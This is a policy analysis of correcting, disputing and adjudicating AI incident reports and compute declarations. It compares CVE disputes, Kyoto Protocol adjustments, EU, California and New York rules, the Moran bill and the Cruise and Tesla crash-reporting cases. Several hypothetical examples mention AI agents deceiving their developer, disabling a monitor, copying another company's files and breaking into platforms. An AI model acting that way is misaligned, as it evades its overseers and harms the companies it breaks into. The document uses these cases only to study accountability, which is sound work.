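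Disputed CVE records are rare, according to a count by CVE Board member Tod Beardsley in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). In early January 2026, 120 of the 40,480 records for 2025 (about 0.3%) were tagged as disputed, and owners had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Beardsley suggests that most records may be fine, or that disputing one may be so laborious that few people bother.

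One case from 2026 lends some support to the second explanation. A researcher wanted a CVE record for a bug in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, but curl's developers thought the bug too unlikely to cause harm. According to *a CVE dispute*, a post on daniel.haxx.se by one of those developers, the dispute reached them on 10 February. MITRE, the organisation handling it, asked them to explain their decision again in May and in June, and they gave much the same answer each time. MITRE agreed with them on 24 June, after 134 days.

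The same post explains why an unnecessary entry does harm. Curl's software library has about thirty billion installations, so every new CVE record sets off work in security teams around the world. A mistaken entry in a list of AI incidents would rarely cause that much work, but it could make a safe model look dangerous or distract officials from a serious case.

The CVE programme hasn't settled whether a warning tag on a disputed record is enough. In a board discussion of permanently disputed records, some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others preferred to show both views and let users decide according to their own circumstances (CVE Board, 2025). For AI incidents, showing both views helps a reader who wants to understand one event, but not an official who has to decide whether to count it in this year's total. An aggregator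 that uses such a tag should therefore publish the total both with and without the disputed cases.

### The Kyoto Protocol: a substitute estimate

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that set emission limits for richer countries, allowed reviewers to replace a country's figure. Each country compiled an inventory of its emissions, and expert teams reviewed it. If they found a serious problem, they could make an "adjustment", which a UN climate convention document (UNFCCC, 2000) describes as "substitution of a revised technical estimate". The document limits adjustments to data that are incomplete or calculated in a way that breaks the agreed guidelines, so reviewers couldn't change a figure merely because they preferred another method.

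A draft of the UNFCCC's decision on adjustments allowed reviewers to start calculating an adjustment only after the country had had opportunities to correct the problem itself. It also required their estimate to be conservative, so that it would not understate emissions. A country that disagreed could contest the adjustment before the treaty's Compliance Committee.

UNFCCC's *Proposed amendments to the rules of procedure* (2013) notes that the expert review team began the adjustment procedure, while the convention's secretariat kept the accounts. Separating the two jobs would help an AI aggregator concerned about its neutrality. The staff who receive filings and help developers complete them could leave any replacement of reported figures to outside experts.

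UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2011) explains that a country's starting figures entered the accounting database only after reviewers had finished and any open compliance questions had been resolved. According to GHG Management Institute's *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, reviewing and accepting a year's submissions took little more than two years. By then, an AI developer might have replaced the model in question several times.

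A conservative estimate works well for enforcing a limit, because a country that thinks the substitute is too high can send better data and gains nothing by withholding them. The same would be true of a developer facing a compute threshold. But a conservative estimate is deliberately high, so it is a poor choice for statistics. Suppose the evidence suggests that A used between 20 and 40 units of compute, most likely 30. A cautious regulator would use 40, which would raise the total for the five developers from 48 to 58. An aggregator should therefore keep separate figures for deciding legal duties and for calculating totals.

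Under UNFCCC's *Technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2* (2003), the secretariat was also to let review teams practise the adjustment methods on real inventories between 2003 and 2005, if the country concerned agreed. An AI aggregator could practise by estimating the compute of models whose developers are willing to reveal the true figure afterwards. It would learn how large its errors are before anyone had to rely on its estimates.

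### California: amendments and yearly summaries

California's law on incident reports is close to only collecting. Developers may amend their reports but don't have to. The statute doesn't stop the Office of Emergency Services from sending a report back with questions, but it sets no deadline for a reply. The US rule on greenhouse gas reporting requires corrections and sets a deadline for them.

The office must send its first anonymised annual summary to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Amendments don't fit easily into this process, because each summary covers only incidents reviewed since the last one and the law doesn't require the office to revise old summaries. Suppose a developer reports an incident in 2027, the office counts it in the next summary, and the developer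 discovers a year later that the model's behaviour was part of a planned test. The incident should be removed from the earlier total, but it will stay there unless the office chooses to revise that summary.

Outsiders will find it hard to spot such mistakes. They can't see the incident reports, and CalMatters points out that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The annual summary won't reveal which models were involved.

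### What nobody can check in an anonymised total

Suppose the first summary lists nine incidents, four of them from developers' internal use of their models. A company that an AI agent broke into cannot tell whether its case is one of the nine, or whether the developer described it correctly. If the office has counted one incident twice and missed another, the total is still nine. The summary also doesn't show whether the incidents came from nine developers or just one, and legislators would need to respond very differently in each case.

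If the number falls to six the next year, researchers can't investigate why from the two totals alone. They would also need to know which developers had filed and roughly what had happened.

Without naming anyone, the office could also publish how many developers filed reports, how many reports they amended or withdrew, and how many a second party confirmed. It could give each report a random receipt number and publish the receipt numbers of the reports it counted. A developer or victim who had filed a report could then check that the summary included it, but no one else could identify the report from its number.

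Anonymised compute totals are just as hard to check. If an aggregator published only the total of 33 for the five developers, nobody outside could see that A had declared only half its compute. If the aggregator published A's figure of 15, a researcher could compare that figure with the size of A's clusters.

A total doesn't fully protect the developers' secrets either. If all five filed honestly and the aggregator published 48, B could subtract its own 10 and learn that the other four used 38 together. If B knew that A was by far the largest, it could use 38 as an upper limit for A's compute, only 27% above the true figure. Publishing only totals can therefore keep researchers from checking the record while still revealing quite a lot to competitors.

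### The European Union: changing the status and leaving the figure

Unlike California, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and compute is only one possible ground. The editors whose collection includes the study by Erben and colleagues also mention scores on capability and safety benchmarks, and how widely people use a model.

Suppose a developer used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model but recorded 9 × 10^24 in its documentation, and so never notified the Commission. The Commission classifies the model as posing systemic risk anyway, because it does very well on tests and has millions of users. The developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, just as if it had filed correctly. But its documentation still lists 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who used it to calculate how much compute had gone into models on the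 European market would get a total that was 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP too low.

This is a good solution for the Commission's purposes. If officials can directly measure what a model can do, they can act without first settling a dispute over chip-hours or accusing the developer of lying.

It is a poor solution for anyone who needs accurate compute figures. The classification doesn't show that the declared figure is wrong, because the Commission could classify a model that really did use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same grounds. If the Commission doubts a declared figure, it should record those doubts separately and ask the developer for an amendment, whether or not it classifies the model.

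### What to keep when an entry changes

Any correction should leave behind enough information for someone else to judge it. The aggregator should keep the original filing, date each change, give the reason for it and record the filer's reply. For developer A, the entry might look like this after six months (the dates are invented):

| Date | Made by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Developer A | Declares 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
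| 20 April | Aggregator | Asks about the figure, because chip-hours and energy use suggest about 3 × 10^26; reply due in 45 days |
| 2 June | Developer A | Replies that half the chips were serving users, but sends no logs |
| 1 July | Aggregator | Attaches a warning and publishes its estimate of 3 × 10^26, with A's reply |
| 9 September | Developer A | Amends the figure to 2.9 × 10^26 after finding training jobs that it had left out |

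Without the original figure, nobody could later investigate whether A's first declaration was an honest mistake, or explain why the total for the five developers was 33 in the May report and 47 in the October report. The aggregator also has to revise the old total. If it left 33 in place and the developers used the same amount of compute the next year, the published series would wrongly show growth of 42%.

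Records in the CVE list don't come with an obvious account of past changes, so Beardsley had to write a script to go through the archive of old versions and count how many records their owners had withdrawn. Most users of an AI aggregator's data won't write such a script, but they could read a dated list of changes beside each entry.

The aggregator should treat rule changes differently from corrections. The CVE programme doesn't apply new rules retroactively to records it has already published. If the European Commission changed what developers have to count, an old figure that followed the earlier rule would still be correct under that rule. The aggregator could add a recalculated figure to make comparisons possible, but it should label each figure with the rule used to calculate it and not mark the old one as an error.

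Greenhouse gas reporters must keep the documents that support any revision for three years. An AI aggregator should probably keep its own revision history for longer, because storage costs little and fraud may take years to emerge. It doesn't have to publish all of that history. If an original incident report contains personal data or describes a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, the aggregator can seal the original and show only that it exists, when it arrived and which parts of the public entry have changed since.

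Hearing the developer before attaching a warning takes time, 72 days in A's case. That delay is acceptable for a compute figure, since people rarely need to act on one the same week, but it is too long for an incident report that wrongly implies other companies are safe. For such a report, the aggregator should publish a provisional warning at once and invite the developer to answer within a few days. If the developer turns out to be right, the aggregator should remove the warning from the current entry but keep it in the history.

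## Who should decide disputed and fraudulent filings

A warning shows readers that a figure is in doubt, but it doesn't settle who is right. If developer A had kept insisting that it used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, an adjudicator would eventually have had to rule on the figure, and perhaps on whether A had lied. Adjudication is one of four jobs that some body has to do. The others are receiving the filing, investigating it by collecting evidence the developer didn't volunteer, and hearing any appeal.

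### Should one body do everything?

An office that receives every developer's filings knows what normal utilisation looks like and which explanations other companies have given. If the same office also investigates, it can question a filing and then demand logs without first explaining the case to another agency. The time saved matters because companies may delete their logs after 90 days. The office can also resolve a simple error, such as a mistyped exponent, in an afternoon.

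Problems arise when the same office also rules on disputes. If it has published its own estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and developer A challenges that estimate, the office would be judging its own work. Staff who have spent six months building a case are poorly placed to notice an innocent explanation. They might also be too lenient, since a finding of fraud would mean that the totals they published were wrong. A developer will probably be more guarded if the official helping it with a form can later fine it.

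When the tasks are split, each new body has to learn the case, and a prosecutor can't act on a report that nobody passed on. The most valuable separation is probably between investigating filings and ruling on them. Having different bodies receive and investigate filings mostly causes delay.

The table shows how three laws and one American bill divide the work.

| | EU | California | New York (from 2027) | Moran bill |
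|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Commerce Department |
| Investigates | AI Office, with outside experts if needed | Attorney General, after the Office's review | Attorney General; DIGIT for disclosure statements | Commerce Department |
| Rules | European Commission | Court | Court; DIGIT for disclosure statements | Commerce Department |
| Hears appeals | EU Court of Justice | Higher courts | Courts | Federal courts, under general law |
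| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements | $2 million per violation per day |

### The European Union, step by step

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so one institution receives filings, investigates them and rules on them. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough.

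The first formal step is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply, the deadline, and the fines for a false answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is wrong.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows it to demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, but it must first consider any contracts they have had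 with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Few people know the most advanced models well without having worked with a developer, so a strict reading of this rule could exclude many qualified experts.

These powers are more useful for settling disputes about what a model can do than about how it was trained. An evaluation can show that a model is surprisingly good for its declared compute, but the developer can still credit better algorithms. Inspecting premises and interviewing staff would help more, but Mondaq describes such powers only for certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. The Commission apparently has to rely on whatever training logs the developer hands over.

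The Commission can next take corrective measures, requiring a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Interim measures require only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound on the evidence so far.

Before fining a developer, the European Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its answer. *Article 101* covers both intentional and negligent infringements, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone lied. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal request restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

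The developer can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The possibility of an increase makes a weak appeal risky. The Court is the only independent adjudicator in the process, and it gets involved only after the Commission has decided.

A panel of outside scientists can raise a suspected case but doesn't decide it. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. If a panel member noticed a powerful model that no one had declared, an alert would put the suspicion on record, and the Commission would decide whether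 to pursue it.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The best-supported date for the Commission's first use of these powers is 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, but that can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

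The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set of questions covered safety, security and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another covered copyright and summaries of training data. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include reporting serious incidents. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, asked for compute figures. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but a cash.ch headline, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic.

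People have also confused the AI Act's two penalties for misleading replies. The lower one, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, is for false information about AI systems given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify products. A model developer that misleads the Commission faces a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

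The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking that answering was optional. Companies can decline to answer a "simple" request about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, although they can be fined for a wrong answer. But under Article 91, a model developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

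The AI Office may struggle to check all the replies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 of them, about one for each company that received a request. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38 people. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements.

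### California and New York: the attorney general sues

California separates these tasks further. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and a court then rules. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

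This protects developers from an official who is both accuser and judge, but the two offices are weakly connected. SB 53 allows the Office to pass reports to other state agencies but doesn't require it to tell the Attorney General when a report looks false. The law also doesn't give the Office any specific power to demand logs.

The penalties also have a gap, because all frontier developers must report incidents but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and hid an incident would break the law without facing this penalty.

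The clause also doesn't clearly cover false incident reports. It penalises a failure to report, a failure to send a "compliant document", and materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a large developer reports on time that its agent deceived it and disabled a monitor, but leaves out that the agent also copied files from another company. The Attorney General would have to argue that the report wasn't compliant, or that the omission misled the state about catastrophic risk. Either argument might work, but a rule against false incident reports would be clearer.

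New York has a similar plan but gives its office more power. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can also impose some penalties itself. Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their identity and owners. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file the statement or correct false information in it.

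DIGIT might later be able to use that power to correct compute figures. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and DIGIT can make rules to implement the law, so it could try to require a compute figure and then penalise a developer that left a false one uncorrected. The charge would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million, so the Attorney General would still have to handle serious fraud.

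Neither California nor New York gives the victim of an incident much of a role. Only California's Attorney General can sue for that state's penalties, and New York's law explicitly does not create a private right to sue. Neither state requires officials to review a victim's report. The EU gives slightly more of a role to firms that build products on another company's model. They can file a formal complaint, and if it leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear them before closing the case. A company like Hugging Face would have that right only if it also built products on another company's model.

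### The Moran bill: nearly everything in one department

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would put almost all the tasks in one place. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 25 June. It had gained two Democratic cosponsors by late August, according to PolicyRisk's *HR 9477*. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour, theft of model weights and certain dangerous capabilities. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

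The department could then issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath, inspect records and order a developer to produce anything it had left out. After giving the developer notice and a chance for a hearing, it could impose a penalty of up to $2 million. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report 30 days late could in theory lead to $60 million in penalties. The department would have to weigh the developer's culpability and good-faith efforts to comply, and could ask the Attorney General to collect unpaid penalties in court.

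The bill treats false reporting separately from the incident itself. Officials could use a report to decide whether the developer had met its reporting duties, but not to punish it for the events described, which would require independent evidence. An adjudicator would therefore have to track where each fact came from, which is hard when the same department investigates both the report and the incident.

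The Commerce Department's powers of investigation are much better suited to fraud than California's. The weak point is that the department also rules on the cases it investigates, which is a problem in practice as well as in principle. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant accused of securities fraud is entitled to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties. A developer that the Commerce Department fined for a fraudulent report would probably raise the same objection. Sending contested fraud cases to a court from the start would avoid that objection.

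### Cruise: a report that left out the worst part

No authority appears to have punished an AI developer for a false compute declaration or incident report of the kind these laws cover. The nearest case concerns self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet.

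The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA. On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play because of technical difficulties. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although it had to cover events before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the report or mention the dragging in another report filed ten days after the crash.

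Evidence that Cruise itself had supplied therefore exposed the omission. An official could have found the discrepancy by comparing the video with the report on the day they arrived. When an AI incident form requires only a short statement, the recipient has nothing to compare it with.

Two authorities dealt with the case. NHTSA treated it as incomplete reporting, and Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024. NHTSA's *Consent Order* also records that Cruise rechecked its earlier crash reports and amended four. An aggregator should likewise want one bad report to prompt a check of the rest. Federal prosecutors treated the case as a crime, that of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The FBI and the Transportation Department's inspector general had investigated. Cruise admitted responsibility and paid a $500,000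 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors proceed with the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years.

The two payments came to $2 million. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results, among other things. But because the company settled both cases, no judge or jury had to decide what evidence proves that an omission was deliberate. A contested trial would have had to weigh Cruise's handing over the full video, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide what the video showed, against its failure to correct the report afterwards.

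### Tesla: late reports and a technical explanation

Timing can be just as hard to judge. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's crash reports. According to NHTSA (2025), many reports arrived several months or more after the crash, although most of these were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of it. Some came in a single batch and others one by one. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it.

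NHTSA set out to assess what caused the delays, how many reports they affected, and whether the fix worked. An aggregator should ask the same questions. A batch of old reports fits Tesla's explanation, since a company that repairs a broken system may find many missed cases at once, but the company could also have knowingly withheld them. Server records showing when each crash's data reached Tesla, and who opened it, would help distinguish the two.

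The inquiry also raises the question of what a company ought to have known. A 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey argues that if a crash destroys a car's data connection, Tesla's automated reporting system receives nothing, so some of the most serious crashes may be missing. If the filing deadline starts only when a company receives notice of a crash, the company could miss those crashes without ever filing late. An AI developer that doesn't search its agents' logs could miss incidents in the same way, though the EU could at least argue that the developer had been negligent.

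### Other candidates: boards, courts, experts and an international body

An independent investigation board finds out what happened without punishing anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, determines the probable cause of air crashes and recommends changes. It cannot impose fines, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. It is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's decisions. A similar board would suit a disputed account of an AI incident, especially if the aggregator had ignored warnings. It would suit fraud less well, because fraud calls for punishment and people talk more freely to investigators who aren't deciding their punishment.

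Courts are good at handling the questions an investigation board avoids, because they can examine witnesses under oath and decide whom to believe. They are also independent of both the aggregator and the developer. But they are slow, and few judges could say whether a mixture-of-experts model's compute should include the compute used for its original parts.

An expert panel could answer that question in a week. It could also judge whether a utilisation of 13% is plausible, or whether a model's behaviour amounts to deception. But it needs someone else to obtain the logs, and its members may have worked for the developer or a competitor. Experts also have no special ability to tell what an executive was thinking.

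The International Atomic Energy Agency shows how an international body might combine these roles. Its inspectors check countries' declarations of nuclear material. Under the agency's statute, they report any non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the country to correct it and reports the matter to the UN Security Council. The Kyoto Protocol similarly separated technical reviewers from a Compliance Committee.

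The inspectors can therefore describe what they found without having to consider the diplomatic consequences. But governments may have reasons to delay a decision. In November 2003 the agency's director general reported that Iran had repeatedly breached its obligations. The board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when 22 members voted in favour, one voted against and 12 abstained. Most AI models would be out of date before a process that long ended.

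An AI aggregator could also separate investigation from judgment, while keeping politics out of the judgment. Its investigators would record their findings, and independent experts who had no part in the investigation would rule on them. An international version would mainly help when two countries reached different conclusions about the same model, but it would need governments to give it access to developers' records. For now, the most practical arrangement is probably a regulator that investigates, experts who advise on technical points, and a court that rules on serious penalties. The regulator can settle the many small disputes itself, provided the developer can appeal.

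### Notice, reply and secrecy

Whoever decides the case, the developer has to know exactly what it is accused of. The notice should give the disputed figure, the competing estimate, the evidence and the counting rule used, rather than just state that the compute figure appears too low.

In EU proceedings, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask for more time. Its answer can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. These limits seem sufficient for explaining a spreadsheet, but a developer that has to rebuild a year of training logs may need the annexes and an extension.

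The evidence may include other companies' secrets, which limits what the developer can see. The Commission gives the developer every document cited in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts blacked out. The developer can also hire a few outside lawyers and technical experts, named in advance, to see almost the whole file without redactions, but they can't tell the developer what the hidden parts contain. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

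Suppose the Commission argues that no company could have reached certain test scores with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and relies on a competitor's confidential training records. The accused developer's outside expert can see those records but its engineers can't, so the expert has to judge whether the comparison is fair without asking the people who know the model best. This is still better than letting the developer read its competitor's records, or letting the Commission rely on evidence that nobody on the developer's side has tested.

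### How certain the adjudicator has to be

American courts use three main standards of proof. In most civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than not. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the Attorney General's penalty cases, so the ordinary civil one would presumably apply. It does set standards for lawsuits by employees who suffer retaliation for reporting concerns. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

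The outcome of a case about compute can depend on the standard of proof. Suppose investigators know nothing about a model except an independent estimate of its training compute, and such estimates fall within a factor of two of the true value 95% of the time. The table shows how high the estimate must be under each standard to establish that the model crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Courts don't define the standards as percentages, so the percentages in the middle column are rough interpretations.

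| Standard | Probability needed | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Above 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Clear and convincing | About 75% | About 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | About 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

An estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 would therefore be enough under the first two standards but not the third.

Even that conclusion is too strong if the investigators picked the developer because its estimate was high. If 30 honest developers each trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same measurement error would put about three of the estimates above 1.4 × 10^25 by chance. Before alleging anything, the investigators should make a second estimate from different records, such as the cloud provider's bills.

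All this bears only on whether the figure is wrong. Fraud depends on whether the developer believed the figure it filed. A developer that knowingly files a figure below its own best estimate has lied, even if the gap is too small for any outside estimate to detect, and a single internal spreadsheet could prove it. A developer that declares a third of its true compute because a script skipped two of its three data centres has made a far larger error, but it hasn't committed fraud unless someone knew.

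A pattern of errors can help show that a developer knew its declarations were wrong. If honest mistakes are equally likely to be too high or too low, five independent ones will all be too low only 1 time in 32. But if the developer used the same faulty script for all five declarations, it made only one mistake. The adjudicator should therefore ask how the developer produced each figure before drawing any conclusion.

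Carelessness falls between fraud and innocent error. The exception for honest statements in California and New York requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a developer that sincerely believed a figure it never checked might not qualify. The EU can fine developers for negligence. An adjudicator should therefore ask what the developer believed, how it measured its compute, and whether it reviewed the result.

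The adjudicator should rule separately on whether the filing was wrong and on whether the developer knew it was wrong. The aggregator could correct the record after the first ruling, without waiting for a fraud case that might take years.

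## Making honest reporting worthwhile

Most filings will never reach an adjudicator, so their accuracy depends largely on what developers expect to gain or lose when they file. For a developer that cares only about money, lying doesn't pay if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million (an invented figure) by hiding an incident, because reporting it would delay a product launch. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter this developer, which would still be $49 million ahead even if officials caught it every time. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion can be fined up to 3% of that, or $600 million. The maximum fine would be enough to deter it if the chance of detection were above 50 / 600, or about 8%.

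But $600 million is the maximum fine. If the developer expects a tenth of that, the chance of detection has to be above 83% for honest reporting to be worthwhile. An aggregator usually can't change the penalty, but it can check more filings and tell developers that it does.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer keeps its $50 million even when officials catch it. The European Commission can take some of that away by restricting or recalling a model. If detection cancels the whole gain, the condition becomes:

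chance of detection × (penalty + gain) > gain

This makes little difference for the $600 million penalty, which now requires a chance of detection above 7.7% instead of 8.3%. The $1 million penalty can now work, but only if the chance of detection is above 98%. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of EU enforcement. Weijdema thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

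Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. If an honest developer has a 2% chance of wrongly receiving the $600 million penalty, honest reporting costs it $12 million on average. The chance of catching a liar then has to rise from 8.3% to 10.3% for honesty to remain the better choice.

Repeat filings help the aggregator because a developer that lies has to avoid detection each time. If each of five filings has a 3% chance of exposing the lie, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. This assumes that each filing gives officials an independent chance to catch the lie. If they run the same check on the same false logs five times, they will probably miss it every time. If the lie were exposed, officials would also doubt everything else the developer had filed, and customers might leave.

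An employee who writes a false figure may care more about this year's bonus than about a fine the company pays in five years' time. Personal penalties would change that calculation, though they could also frighten staff into hiding honest mistakes. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes offering companies lower penalties for reporting often protect the employees involved as well. Schemes for employees who come forward themselves are rare.

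### Lower penalties for coming forward

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model in which officials catch only some offenders. A lower but certain penalty for people who report themselves can deter about as well as a higher penalty that they may escape.

With the $600 million penalty and a 10% chance of detection, a developer that lies loses $60 million on average. If the law offered a reduced penalty of $59 million to any developer that admitted a false filing before officials asked about it, a developer with $50 million to gain from lying would still have no reason to lie. One with $70 million to gain would lie under either rule, but would then lose slightly less by confessing than it would on average by risking the full fine. Officials would learn about the false filing, and deterrence would hardly change.

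Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. First, officials don't have to detect those who report themselves. Suppose 20 of 100 filings are false and officials check a random 10%, or ten filings. If all 20 developers confess, officials can check eight of the other 80, and each of those still has the same chance of being checked. Second, a developer that confesses pays a known amount instead of risking a fine that might bankrupt it.

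The discount can easily be too generous. With a reduced penalty of $20 million, the developer could lie, gain $50 million, confess, and end up $30 million ahead. The reduced penalty here must be above $50 million to deter the lie and below $60 million to encourage a confession, and officials won't know either number precisely. Making the developer give up its gain when it confesses would help, because even a small extra penalty would then leave it worse off than if it had been honest.

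The offer should also end when the aggregator asks its first question. By then the chance of detection may have risen to 80%, and the expected loss to $480 million. Any developer that had lied would rather pay $59 million than face that loss, so if it knew the offer would stay open, it could wait until it was questioned.

An honest mistake still calls for correction without blame. The developer didn't choose to make it, so waiving the penalty for a promptly corrected mistake doesn't encourage anyone to lie.

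A discount for coming forward also requires a large full penalty. If the maximum is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, hiding a violation costs $100,000 on average, so the reduced penalty would have to be below $100,000 for reporting to be cheaper. The Illinois General Assembly's law ties penalties to the severity of the violation and offers no express discount for coming forward.

### Who may use a candid incident report

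Details such as what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short make an incident report useful, but Hoefer warns that they could also help plaintiffs and prosecutors. If a developer expects a full account to add $20 million to its legal costs, and a vague one to bring a penalty of at most $1 million, it will probably write a vague one.

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. The two goals often call for opposite designs, since people are unlikely to volunteer a report to an agency that might fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both could require separate systems, such as one that collects voluntary reports for learning and another in which reports from citizens can lead to audits.

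Aviation is the usual model for learning from incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, explains that aviation staff who voluntarily and promptly report a near miss almost always qualify for immunity from discipline. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, one American programme sends reports to NASA instead of the aviation regulator and removes identifying details before anyone else sees them.

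Removing names would work less well for AI because the field has so few leading developers. Anyone who read that 1,200 agents had broken into a platform for sharing models would know the report came from OpenAI. AI developers would therefore need legal protection as well, and the main kinds differ in how much they protect.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records law | Outsiders obtaining the aggregator's copy on request | Use by officials, and court orders for the developer's own copy |
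| Confidential handling | Officials reading the report without a need to know | Transfers to other agencies that the law permits |
| Limit on use | Use of the report itself as evidence about the incident | Cases based on logs, witnesses and other evidence |
| Liability safe harbour | Penalties or lawsuits over the reported event | Only the cases that the law excludes |

Illinois, like California, exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public-records law, and it also exempts auditors' working papers that reach the state. But developers there must send their incident reports to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue them for most of the law's penalties, so the exemption doesn't protect them from the official they have most reason to fear.

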